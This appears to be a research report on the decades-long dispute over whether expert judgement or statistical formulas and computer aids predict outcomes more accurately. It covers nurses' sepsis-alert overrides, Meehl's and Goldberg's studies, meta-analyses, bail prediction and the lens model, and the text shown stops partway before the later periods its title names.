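# Expert judgement versus computer decision aids, 1954 to 2026

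## What the dispute was about and the terms it needs

In expert judgement, an experienced person weighs the facts of a case in their head to reach a conclusion, such as whether a patient has an infection, a prisoner will reoffend after release, or a firm will go bankrupt. A decision aid is any formula or program that gives that person a recommendation or prediction for the case. Since the 1950s, psychologists, philosophers and engineers have disputed which of the two is more accurate, and what the person still adds once the computer has produced an answer. The dispute began over formulas that a clerk could work out by hand, and it now includes AI systems whose workings their users cannot follow. A recurring practical question is when a human overseer, a person whose job is to check a system's output and who can override it, improves the final decision.

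A case from an American emergency department illustrates most of the dispute. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's electronic system flashed a warning for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. As Scientific American reported in *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids at once, which was the protocol. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not keeping up and that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

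It seems Hart's answer should have stood, but it is harder to say what the computer got wrong. The alert was a warning that the woman might have sepsis, and nothing in the published account shows that she did not. If Hart was right, the mistake was in the response to the alert, when the staff followed a protocol that called for fluids and made no allowance for failing kidneys.

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received the same kind of alert but followed it, according to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal report. She was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm did not account for her patient's leukaemia. But she understood that she had to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override, and that she could be disciplined if she was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood, at some risk of infecting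 him, and the sepsis test came back negative. The medical center disputed her reading of the rules, saying that the protocol was recommended, not required, and that nurses face no discipline for an override unless it is blatantly against standards of care.

Both stories favour the nurse, but they are weak evidence about nurses in general. Both came from the nurses themselves, and a nurse who ignores an alert and then loses the patient has less reason to talk to a reporter. St. Rose declined to comment on the case, and the *Nurses* listing in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms and near misses involving AI, attaches "reportedly" or "purportedly" to almost every part of Hart's account. To find out whether the person's answer or the aid's should stand in general, somebody has to take many cases, record what each concluded, and compare both with what turned out to be true.

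### Observing, combining, overriding

A person working with a decision aid can do three separate jobs. Observing means collecting the facts of a case and coding them, or putting them into a form that a colleague or a program can use. Combining means turning those facts into a conclusion. Overriding means deciding that the aid is wrong this time and going against it. Hart did all three within a few minutes when he noticed the catheter, combined that fact with the low blood pressure and the planned fluids, and refused the order.

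People at the bedside have their clearest advantage in observation. Ziad Obermeyer, a professor of health policy at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models work mostly from electronic records, which leave out important things: "How are they answering questions? How are they walking?" Beebe had a similar complaint about a chest sensor that her hospital tried out, which tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. The hospital had said it would help catch haemorrhagic strokes early. Beebe pointed out that the early signs of such a stroke are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty in rousing the patient. The sensor measured none of these, and better calculations could not have supplied the missing information.

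That advantage does not automatically extend to combining information. A team at Columbia University built a program called Concern that combines nurses' observations. It tracks how often nurses check on a patient and what they write, including notes such as "seems off", and sorts patients into three levels of risk. The American psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl made the same distinction between observing and combining in their review of the research, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993). They used "clinical" and "statistical" for two ways of combining data, whatever the data's source. A formula applied to a nurse's impressions is still a statistical method, and a psychologist who forms a view from a sheet of test scores is still using clinical judgement.

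Much of the dispute comes from treating these jobs as one. In Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study, which that review includes, pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. They rated each slide on nine features and gave it an overall severity rating. The overall ratings bore almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the nine feature ratings did predict survival, though modestly. So the pathologists were useful as observers but poor at combining what they had observed, and a comparison that scored only their overall ratings would have missed the value of their observations.

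The confusion can also favour the expert. In a 1989 study of intensive care, a specialist physician predicted outcomes better than APACHE-II, a score that hospitals calculate from a patient's physiological measurements and chronic illnesses. But the physician had taken a history and examined the patient, while the score used only its fixed inputs. The physician may have won by combining the facts better or only by having more of them. Dawes and colleagues argue that such a win does not show who combines facts better, because the formula might have won with the same facts. Someone who defends experts with a story like Hart's and someone who attacks them with a study like Einhorn's can therefore both be right.

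The line between observing and combining is not always clear. Anyone can tick "dialysis catheter" on a form, but "this patient looks ill" is already a small conclusion drawn from skin, posture and voice. Nearly every input to a formula depends on some human judgement. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that when a formula takes an expert's overall impression as an input, it is unclear whether the expert has supplied a fact or done part of the combining.

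Overriding an aid takes another skill, because the overseer has to judge the aid as well as the case. A nurse can know a lot about sepsis and still not know which alerts are false. Researchers can study this skill separately by showing people a formula's answer, letting them change it, and checking whether the changes improve it.

To override a system, a person also needs permission and the will to use it. National Nurses United, a nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24 percent said AI had prompted them towards choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Of that group, 17 percent could override the system themselves, 31 percent could not, and 34 percent needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The union campaigns on the subject and the answers are self-reported, so the figures are better evidence of how free nurses feel than of how often the systems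 err. People who have the authority to override may also rarely use it. Pennsylvania's parole board could overrule its interviewers' recommendations, but it did so only once in 743 decisions in 1977 and 1978.

### Clinical judgement, formulas, intuition and expertise

Those parole hearings also illustrate the two methods in dispute. An interviewer read a prisoner's file, talked to the prisoner, and rated the risk of future crime on a short scale. This is clinical judgement, which means combining the facts of a case in one's head to reach a conclusion. The term comes from clinical psychology, but it also covers loan officers, admissions committees and football pundits. Researchers then used the records of released prisoners to work out how to predict failure on parole from three facts: the type of offence, the number of convictions, and the number of prison rules broken in the last year. This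 is a formula, also known as an actuarial or statistical method, which means a fixed rule, based on recorded outcomes, that turns the facts of a case into a conclusion.

Most of the formulas in the early studies are linear, meaning that each fact gets a weight and the prediction is the weighted sum. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) calls a linear model proper if its weights are the ones that best predict the outcome of interest. Whatever the weights, two people who enter the same facts into a formula get the same answer, while two interviewers may judge the same facts differently.

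*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) restates the conditions a problem must meet for the classic comparisons between experts and formulas, which are a small set of possible outcomes and data that a machine can read. Parole fits, since a prisoner either fails within the year or does not, and the three facts are in the file. Hart's problem fits less well. Whether the woman had sepsis is a yes-or-no question, but deciding what to do for her meant choosing among treatments, and the decisive fact was a tube under her collarbone.

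Intuition is narrower than clinical judgement. It is a judgement that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning, usually because the person recognises a familiar pattern. An interviewer who lists the points for and against a prisoner is using clinical judgement without much intuition. The usual example of intuition is nurses in neonatal intensive care who could identify infants developing an infection before blood tests showed it, but could not at first describe how. The psychologist Herbert Simon held that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition", and Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had spent their careers on opposite sides of the dispute, both accepted this definition.

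Researchers have found it hard to agree on who counts as an expert, because their fields apply different tests. One test, described by Kahneman and Klein (2009) in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, relies on the judgement of peers. A fire captain is an expert if colleagues believe that the fire would have spread further under somebody else. The other test compares the professional with the best statistical combination of the same information. An experienced clinician can do better than every novice in the hospital but worse than a formula, passing the first test and failing the second. In this report, "expertise" without qualification has the weaker sense of skill that comes from experience and sets a person above others in the same work. It does not imply greater accuracy than a program. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, treat the conditions under which expertise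 emerges as the key issue, since few researchers still doubt that it exists.

A decision aid is opaque when its user cannot inspect or follow the reasons for its recommendation. Beebe described this from the user's side when she complained about the sepsis alert, "I can't know why. I just have to do it." If the alert had included the readings that triggered it, she could have checked whether leukaemia explained them. The parole formula is not opaque, because anyone with the file can redo the sum by hand. Opacity depends on the user as well as on the program. Human judgement can also be opaque, and the neonatal nurses could not at first explain their reasons either.

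### What a validity of 0.3 or 0.5 means

Validity is the correlation between judgements and what turned out to be true. It runs from 0, for judgements no better than chance, to 1, for judgements that are always right. (Kahneman and Klein use the word differently, for the degree to which a situation offers reliable cues to what will happen next.) Researchers in this dispute report most of their results as correlations, but a figure like 0.3 means little to most people until they convert it into numbers of right and wrong answers.

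The psychologist Robert Rosenthal popularised a simple way to show the size of an effect. *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal, 1982) proposed presenting a correlation as the difference between two success rates. A correlation of 0.32 between a treatment and recovery, for example, becomes a recovery rate of 66 percent with the treatment and 34 percent without it.

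The same arithmetic works for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose 100 of 200 patients have an infection, and a doctor answers "infected" for 100 of the 200. With a validity of 0.3, 65 of the patients the doctor called infected have the infection, and so do 35 of the 100 the doctor cleared. The doctor is right in 130 cases out of 200, or 65 percent. With even splits like these, the share of correct answers is one half plus half the validity, so a validity of 0.5 gives 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

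This rule holds only when the two outcomes are equally common and the judge gives each answer equally often. Far fewer than half of hospital patients have sepsis, so the table adds a case in which one patient in ten has the condition and the aid flags one patient in ten.

| Validity | Correct answers if half the patients have the condition | Correct answers if one in ten has it | Patients with the condition among 100 flagged, if one in ten has it |
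|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 82% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 87% | 37 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 91% | 55 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100 |

When a condition is rare, the share of correct answers is a poor measure of an aid's usefulness. An aid that never raised an alarm would be right for 90 percent of these patients, more often than one with a validity of 0.3, but it would be worthless. The aid with a validity of 0.3 finds almost four times as many sick patients as random flagging would, although 63 of every 100 alerts are wrong. A nurse should therefore expect a negative blood test, like Beebe's, after most alerts from a moderately useful aid. Beebe's result alone doesn't show that she should have ignored the alert. That depends on how much harm a needless test does compared with a missed infection, which a correlation doesn't measure.

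In some studies, both the prediction and the outcome are matters of degree, such as a student's predicted and actual grades. If both follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.3 means that the judge correctly places about 60 percent of students above or below the middle, and a validity of 0.5 means about 67 percent.

### The four groups

Four groups of researchers have taken part in the dispute, mostly without reading one another closely. Psychologists who study prediction, starting from Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction, asked whether a person or a formula reaches the more accurate conclusion from the same facts. Philosophers of skill, chiefly Hubert Dreyfus, who worked with his brother Stuart, an engineer, asked whether an expert's know-how consists of rules, and so whether a program that follows rules could have it. Engineers and psychologists who study automation, usually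 starting from a 1983 paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, asked what happens to people's skill and attention when a machine does the work and they only watch it. Today's researchers on human and AI decisions ask when a person who sees an AI system's recommendation decides better than either the person or the system alone.

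## 1954 to 2000: clinicians compared with statistical formulas

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* opened the dispute, was a clinician himself. A biographical note in his *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences* (1973) records that he held his profession's advanced diploma, listed himself in the Yellow Pages, and, as head of a psychology department, would hire only practising clinicians to teach clinical psychology. The 1954 book grew out of lectures from 1947, and he had trouble finding a publisher for it.

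Meehl compared clinicians with formulas only on predictions with a few possible outcomes, such as whether a student would pass or a parolee would reoffend. Recht notes that Meehl thought clinical skill was indispensable for open-ended questions.

The oldest study Meehl found came from Illinois. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each parolee, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, and counted how many were favourable. Of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable facts, one committed another crime. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. According to Meehl's figures, which Pollock excerpts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, two prison psychiatrists were right 85 and 80 percent of the time when they predicted success, against 76 percent for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 percent of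 the time, against 69 percent for the count. The psychiatrists could also answer "doubtful", so an unknown number of hard cases dropped out of their score, while the count gave an answer for every man. Recht puts the dividing line at ten favourable facts and reports 86 and 51 percent for the count, about level with the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction, so the size of the formula's advantage depends on the dividing line used.

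Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study gave the experts a larger advantage. For 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939, a clerk put two numbers, high school rank and a college aptitude score, into an equation fitted to an earlier class. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers, along with a preliminary interviewer's notes, an eight-page form completed by the student, a vocational interest test, a personality inventory and further aptitude tests. They also interviewed each student before term began. The clerk's predictions of first-term grades had a validity of 0.45 for the men and 0.70 for the women, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors' predictions. Meehl read this as a tie. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later called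 the difference for men significant, but with only 73 men a tie seems the safer reading. On either reading, the counsellors did no better than the clerk despite having more information.

The widest gap appeared in a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Before treatment, Phyllis Wittman scored patients on a 30-item scale, and the hospital's psychiatrists predicted the outcome at a staff conference. The scale was right for about 81 percent of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45 percent. The scale itself was subjective. One item was a psychiatrist's view of whether the patient had an "oral" or an "anal" character, a Freudian distinction, and Wittman had set the weights by judgement from earlier research. Staff meetings also graded the outcomes, which probably made the staff's predictions look more accurate.

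A few people did about as well as the formulas. When three members of the Harvard dean's office predicted the grades of 100 new students in 1936, one was slightly more accurate than the formula, but the validities for all three people and the formula were in the 0.60s, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. In a study of 543 college freshmen, three of fourteen counsellors predicted grades more accurately than a two-variable equation, again by margins that chance could explain, and the other eleven were less accurate.

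Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria were, and in all but one the formula did as well as the clinician or better. The exception, a 1953 study, contained a statistical error, and Grove and Meehl later rescored it as a tie. Nearly all the studies concerned predictions of success in training, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis, and in 1954 Meehl thought it too early for a general law. In a 1955 address, *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, he said that the survey strongly confirmed what theory had led him to expect.

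### The same data and fresh cases

A fair comparison gives the clinician and the formula the same data, but the intensive-care physician who beat APACHE-II had more information than the score used. The early studies routinely broke this condition too, nearly always in the clinician's favour, because clinicians had all the data in the equation and often much more. Grove and Meehl point out that this bias makes a clinician's win hard to interpret but cannot explain a win or tie for the formula.

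Researchers must also test the formula on new cases. If they choose weights to fit one group of people, the weights will partly fit chance features of that group, and the formula will look more accurate than it is. In one study in Meehl's review, skilled readers rated social-work clients on several factors from a first interview. A crude index of those ratings correlated 0.62 with the clients' later progress in the group used to build it, but only 0.52 in 47 new cases. Statisticians call this loss shrinkage. The index still did much better than the readers' own predictions from the same interviews, which had no validity.

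Some of the studies in the book did not meet this second condition, because their researchers tested the equation on the same people whose results had set its weights. Meehl acknowledged this, but he also noted that only seven of the fifteen studies that combined several variables chose the weights by an efficient statistical method, which put the equations at a disadvantage.

### Goldberg's rule and the 29 psychologists

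Lewis Goldberg, a psychologist in Oregon, ran a much cleaner comparison in the 1960s. The task was to tell psychotic patients, who have lost touch with reality, from neurotic ones, who have anxiety or low mood but remain in touch with it. The judgements were based on profiles from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that yields scores on separate scales. Meehl had collected 861 profiles from seven hospitals and clinics and had engaged 29 clinical psychologists, with widely varying training and experience, to judge every one.

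He had picked the task because it should have suited the clinicians. MMPI users believed that psychotic and neurotic profiles differed in their overall pattern, and that adding up single scales would therefore be a very poor substitute for experienced judgement.

Goldberg's rule adds a patient's scores on the L (a tendency to present oneself as implausibly virtuous), Pa (paranoia) and Sc (schizophrenia) scales, then subtracts the scores on Hy (hysteria) and Pt (obsessive worry). An average score on any scale is 50. A total below 45 means neurotic, and 45 or more means psychotic. A patient who scores 50, 70 and 75 on the first three scales and 60 and 65 on the last two has a total of 195 − 125 = 70, which means psychotic. Another who scores 50, 55 and 60, then 75 and 75, has a total of 165 − 150 = 15, which means neurotic.

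On the 861 profiles, which were new to the rule, the average psychologist was right 62 percent of the time, the best psychologist 67 percent, and the rule 70 percent. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, gives the corresponding validities as 0.28, 0.39 and 0.44. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised their validity to 0.35, still short of the rule. (The same paper compares the psychologists with formulas that mimic their own judgements, which bears on why simple formulas do well.)

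The results varied between clinics. In one of the seven, the average psychologist did slightly better than the rule (0.43 against 0.39), and in three the best psychologist did. But the best psychologist changed from clinic to clinic, so nobody could have known in advance which one to rely on. Goldberg marked three of the seven samples as uncontaminated, meaning that the diagnosis used as the right answer was made without using the test. The clinic where the average psychologist did better than the rule was not one of these. In two of the three, the psychologists averaged about 0.15 and the rule about 0.45. In the third the gap was small, 0.20 against 0.27.

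Practice did not close the gap. Goldberg trained judges by telling them the correct diagnosis after each profile, but after 4,000 practice judgements, none had reached the rule's 70 percent accuracy. This is evidence against the view that the psychologists only lacked feedback.

### Two meta-analyses

Grove, Meehl's colleague at Minnesota, set out to pool every comparison of human and mechanical prediction published in English since the 1920s. His group used a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies by converting them to a common scale. They included any study of health or human behaviour that measured the accuracy of at least one human prediction and one mechanical one. They excluded studies in which the human and mechanical predictions were about different people, and some in which clinicians could decline difficult cases. That left 136 studies with 617 comparisons, covering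 diagnosis, parole, military training, business failure and other subjects.

For each study, the group took the median difference between human and mechanical accuracy and treated any difference under 0.1 on the common scale as a tie. Grove and Meehl say this threshold is equivalent to a hit rate of 60 percent against 50, or a validity of 0.57 against 0.50. (Recht's figure of about five percentage points is too low.) An early count found the formula more accurate in 64 studies and the clinician more accurate in 8, with 64 ties. The published version, by Grove and four colleagues in 2000, counted one more study as a tie.

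| | Grove and colleagues, 2000 | Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Health and human behaviour | Predictions by mental health practitioners |
| Results counted | 136 studies | 48 comparisons |
| Formula clearly more accurate | 63 (46%) | 52% |
| No clear difference | 65 (48%) | 38% |
| Clinician clearly more accurate | 8 (6%) | 10% |

Across all the studies, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate, a modest advantage that was too small to matter in nearly half of them. When the two methods are about equally accurate, cost becomes relevant. Meehl calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

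The eight studies that favoured the clinician had no field, profession or other obvious feature in common. This disappointed Grove and Meehl, because one aim of the project was to find the areas where clinicians do better. They attributed the eight results to sampling error and to the extra information that clinicians had in most studies. That explanation came after the fact, but it is plausible because the 71 studies with a clear winner split 63 to 8, and they should have split about evenly if the two methods were equally accurate. The clinicians' experience and years of training also made almost no difference.

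The 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 56 years of research on mental health practitioners only. It drew 48 comparisons from the most rigorous studies, and in these statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate. The gap varied with the kind of prediction, the setting, the type of formula and the amount of information available. Because both groups searched much of the same literature, the second result does not independently confirm the first, but it shows that the finding holds with a different selection of studies and different methods.

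The evidence in medicine may be less one-sided than these totals. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a statistician's notebook last revised in 2025, still states that no case is known in which clinicians reliably outperform formulas. But it also cites a 2023 article by the emergency physician Justin Morgenstern, who argues that the decision rules now common in emergency departments are useless or worse, and it leaves the question open. If he is right, the fault may lie in how people built and applied those rules, and Meehl's general result could still hold.

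### Objections and replies

Several of the early studies tested experts doing their ordinary work. Sarbin's counsellors interviewed students as they always did, and Wittman's psychiatrists made their predictions at a regular staff conference. Other tasks were artificial. Goldberg's psychologists never met the patients and instead sorted printed profiles on an eleven-step scale, which is not how psychologists practise. Research on everyday rules of thumb finds that people judge well under natural conditions, and experiments like Goldberg's may have removed those conditions.

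Clinicians also object that their job is to change what happens to a patient, not to forecast it. Grove and Meehl answer that anyone who picks a treatment is already predicting that it will work better than the alternatives. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a formula fitted to past outcomes predicts what happens under current practice, not how a different choice would change it. The legal scholar Sonja Starr makes this point about sentencing, distinguishing the risk that a person will reoffend from the effect a longer sentence would have on that risk. A formula can predict reoffending very well and still not help a judge estimate the effect of a longer sentence.

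Meehl himself raised the objection that the clinicians in these studies may have been weak. He noted that the guesses of an otherwise undescribed Bavarian physician need not represent the best clinical judgement. Only five of the studies he reviewed scored clinicians separately. He doubted that counting only the best clinician in each study would change the overall tally much, and added that the best in one study may only be the luckiest. Goldberg's results support this, because the top performer kept changing. Grove and Meehl also address clinicians who accept the research but claim to be exceptions. If one or two in a hundred clinicians beat the formula, anyone claiming to be among them needs a record of predictions to prove it, and few clinicians keep one.

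In most of the 136 studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed, the clinicians had more information than the formula, and in none did the formula have more. The clinicians did worse relative to the formula when the data included an interview. Interviews may still contain useful facts, and a formula can take an interviewer's impressions as inputs.

**One objection is that a formula may not fit local patients.** Grove and Meehl reply that a formula that does much better than clinicians elsewhere is unlikely to lose its whole advantage in a new clinic, and that clinicians who trained in another place and time have the same problem. Recht is more concerned, because populations change, predictions become outdated within years, and some medical risk scores stay in use for decades without revision. Grove and Meehl recommend counting hits and misses over a few hundred local cases, which would address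 both concerns if it were done.

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that group statistics do not apply to individuals. If 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of reoffending. In his view, that delinquent will either certainly reoffend or certainly not, and someone who knew all the causes in his life could tell which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to arguments of this kind in 1952 that if every patient is unique, the clinician's memory of earlier patients is no guide either.

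Grove and Meehl make the same reply with an example. A mad dictator forces you to play Russian roulette but lets you choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one loaded with five live rounds and the other with one. You will play only once, and no average is involved, yet nobody would say that the choice doesn't matter.

The revolver example shows, contrary to Allport, that odds matter to a single person, but it is less help in deciding which odds apply to a particular person. The number of rounds in each revolver is known, while a patient belongs to many groups at once (by age, diagnosis, family history), and each group may have a different rate of suicide or recovery. Grove and Meehl concede that choosing this reference class is a real problem. Clinicians face it too, because they have to decide which earlier patients this one resembles.

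Recht's reassessment, from September 2025, gives a mathematical reason to expect the result, without a new experiment. Among people whose recorded facts are identical, let q be the share who go on to reoffend. A forecaster who sees only those facts must give everyone in the group the same forecast p. Under the Brier score, a common penalty equal to the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the group's average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. Other scoring methods have other best forecasts, but each still depends only on q. So if predictions are judged by their average success, the best possible predictor is a statistical rule, and in Recht's view the formula does better almost by definition.

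The word "almost" matters here because the proof concerns the best rule for a given set of facts. Burgess's count and Wittman's scale were not the best rules, and Sarbin's counsellors had facts that the clerk lacked, so the experts could have won. That they seldom did is still an empirical finding about people. Recht has a stronger point about what average accuracy leaves out, since a doctor or a court may weigh benefits to the person concerned that nobody has recorded. A clinician may also notice a rare fact that the formula ignores, which Meehl called the broken-leg case. Meehl proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they say "this one is different", so that "always the actuary will have the final word".

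### Bail and the selective-labels problem

Machine learning allowed researchers to compare judges with statistical predictions on a larger scale than Burgess could. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program on past cases from New York City and compared its choices with the judges'. In their simulation, a court that followed the program could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. Violent crime also fell, and the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities, which matters because a judge might reasonably care more about violence or fairness than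 about the total number of offences.

These effects are much larger than the 10 percent in the meta-analyses, but they refer to crimes avoided and people kept out of jail, whereas the meta-analyses measured accuracy. They also depend on how researchers resolve a problem that Meehl's contemporaries mostly passed over.

The selective-labels problem arises when human decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. A court, for example, learns what a defendant does on release only if it releases the defendant. If a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants with identical files, and 6 of the 60 commit a crime, the program estimates a risk of 10 percent. If the judge jailed the other 40 for no good reason, their risk is also 10 percent, and the program correctly recommends releasing them. But perhaps the judge saw something in the courtroom that was not in the file, such as a threat or obvious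 intoxication, and 16 of the 40 would have offended. Then the true risk for the whole group is 22 percent, and the program's estimate is too low because the judge had already jailed the more dangerous defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the fact that courts assign cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers can start with the people a lenient judge released, whose later behaviour is on record, and have the program jail the riskiest of them on paper until as many are jailed as under a strict judge. If fewer crimes remain than under the strict judge, the program chose better. This test can only add to the lenient judge's jailings, because nobody knows what the people already jailed would have done if released. Both headline figures involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so they rest partly on estimates, and nobody has observed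 them in a working court.

The older studies have the same gap. Burgess studied only men whom the board had already chosen to parole, and Sarbin studied only students who had been admitted. Neither study can show how well the formula or the experts would have judged people who were refused parole or admission.

Later work on reoffending suggests that test conditions can also make human judgement look better than it is. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) revisits an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. Participants were right 62 percent of the time about who would reoffend within two years. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, was right 65 percent of the time. The 2020 experiments found a similarly small gap under the same conditions, but on three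 other datasets the algorithms did better than people. The gap was widest when participants got no feedback after each case. This is closer to a court's position, since a judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether that person would have reoffended if released.

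## 1964 to 1979: why simple formulas won

Meehl's review showed that formulas usually did as well as clinicians or better, but a tally of results could not explain why. A judge who predicts badly may have the wrong idea of which facts matter, or may apply the right idea inconsistently. Or the facts may be only weakly related to the outcome, in which case nobody could predict it well. In 1964 the psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleagues published a way to separate these causes, and researchers in Oregon spent much of the next fifteen years applying it.

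### The lens model

The idea of judgement as a lens came from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. An admissions officer cannot see how well an applicant will do, only grades, test scores and letters, which are cues that lie between the officer and the outcome. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, describe the judgement and the outcome as separate functions of the same cues, so accuracy depends on how well the two functions match.

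To measure the match, a researcher needs a set of cases with the cues in numbers, the judge's predictions, and the outcomes. The researcher fits one linear formula that predicts the outcomes from the cues and another that predicts the judge's answers from the same cues. The judge's validity, r, is then:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- G is knowledge of the weights: the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the judge gives each cue about the importance it deserves.
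- Re is the predictability of the outcome: the validity of the best linear formula for these cues.
- Rs is the consistency of the judge: how closely a linear formula can reproduce the judge's answers.
- C is knowledge that the linear formulas leave out: the correlation between what remains of the judgements and what remains of the outcomes once the linear part of each is gone.

The equation follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any judge, including one who never adds up weighted facts. But calling Rs "consistency" can be misleading, because a judge who reliably follows a rule with exceptions will have an Rs below 1, since a weighted sum cannot reproduce the exceptions. If those exceptions are sound, they raise C.

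Suppose the admissions officer weighs the cues almost correctly (G = 0.9), the outcome is moderately predictable (Re = 0.6), the officer is fairly consistent (Rs = 0.7), and nothing useful lies outside the linear part (C = 0). The officer's validity is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378. A formula fitted to the officer's own past decisions, with no data on how applicants turned out, uses the same weights but applies them identically every time, so Rs becomes 1 and validity rises to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. With evenly split outcomes, this raises the number of correct answers from about 69 to about 77 in a hundred.

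The officer can still predict better than the formula by knowing something it does not capture. The formula leads by 0.54 − 0.378 = 0.162, and each unit of C adds √(1 − 0.36) × √(1 − 0.49), or about 0.57, to the officer's accuracy, so C must exceed about 0.28. This gap shrinks as the officer becomes more consistent, and a perfectly consistent officer would be indistinguishable from the formula.

### Models of the judge

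In psychology, bootstrapping means replacing a judge with a formula fitted to that judge's decisions. It is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name. The idea is older than the lens equation, and Dawes traces it to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later Vice-President under Roosevelt, on what was in a corn judge's mind.

Formulas fitted to an expert's own judgements appealed to Goldberg because they do not need outcome data, which many professionals never get. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates callers' risk but only occasionally learns what happened to them. A formula fitted to the psychologist's ratings would do better than the psychologist if it gained more accuracy by removing the effects of fatigue, boredom and distraction than it lost by ignoring sound exceptions.

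Goldberg fitted a formula to the ratings of each of the 29 psychologists who had sorted 861 test profiles into psychotic and neurotic. Each formula used all eleven scales of the test. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases. (Dawes later gave the number as 26, but Goldberg's figures show 25.) To check that this was not due to chance, Goldberg also fitted formulas to some of the profiles and tested them on the rest. When he used only 86 profiles to build the formulas, 72 percent of them were still more accurate than the psychologist on the other 775.

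The gain was small, though. The typical psychologist had a validity of 0.28 and the typical model 0.31, a difference of one or two correct answers in a hundred. In the lens equation, the achievable validity was 0.46 (Re). Imperfect weights (G = 0.68) lowered this to 0.31, inconsistency (Rs = 0.77) lowered it further to 0.24, and a little knowledge outside the linear part (C = 0.08) raised it to 0.28. The larger loss came from the weights, and a model of the judge cannot repair it because it copies the judge's mistaken weights along with the sound ones.

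In one of the seven clinics the psychologists clearly did better than their models, 0.20 against 0.13. C was 0.19 there, and G was only 0.24. Because the linear part of their judgement was nearly worthless, a C of only about 0.06 was enough to beat a formula that copied it. The psychologists had a real advantage over their models in this clinic, but they were doing poorly there.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling one of them (0.35 against 0.31). A model of the average did slightly worse than the average itself (0.33), because averaging had already removed most of the unevenness in the ratings. Goldberg thought averaging was probably the more powerful method in general, but it requires every clinician to judge every case.

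The one published exception that Dawes knew of in 1979 concerned 43 bank loan officers, who used five financial ratios to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74 percent of the firms, and models of their judgments about 72 percent. Goldberg then pointed out that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled them and refitted the models, the result reversed, and 72 percent of the models beat their officers. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 percent of the firms correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better.

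Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis examined this across many more tasks. Their 2007 draft covers 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, and the version published in *Psychological Bulletin*, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. In the draft, the average judge had a validity of 0.55 and the average model of a judge 0.64. G averaged 0.81, Re 0.79, Rs 0.80 and C 0.05. These figures are much higher than Goldberg's because most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, many with only two or three cues and a highly predictable answer. The 0.64 is also G × Re calculated on the same cases used to fit the models, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that only new cases can really test a model of a judge.

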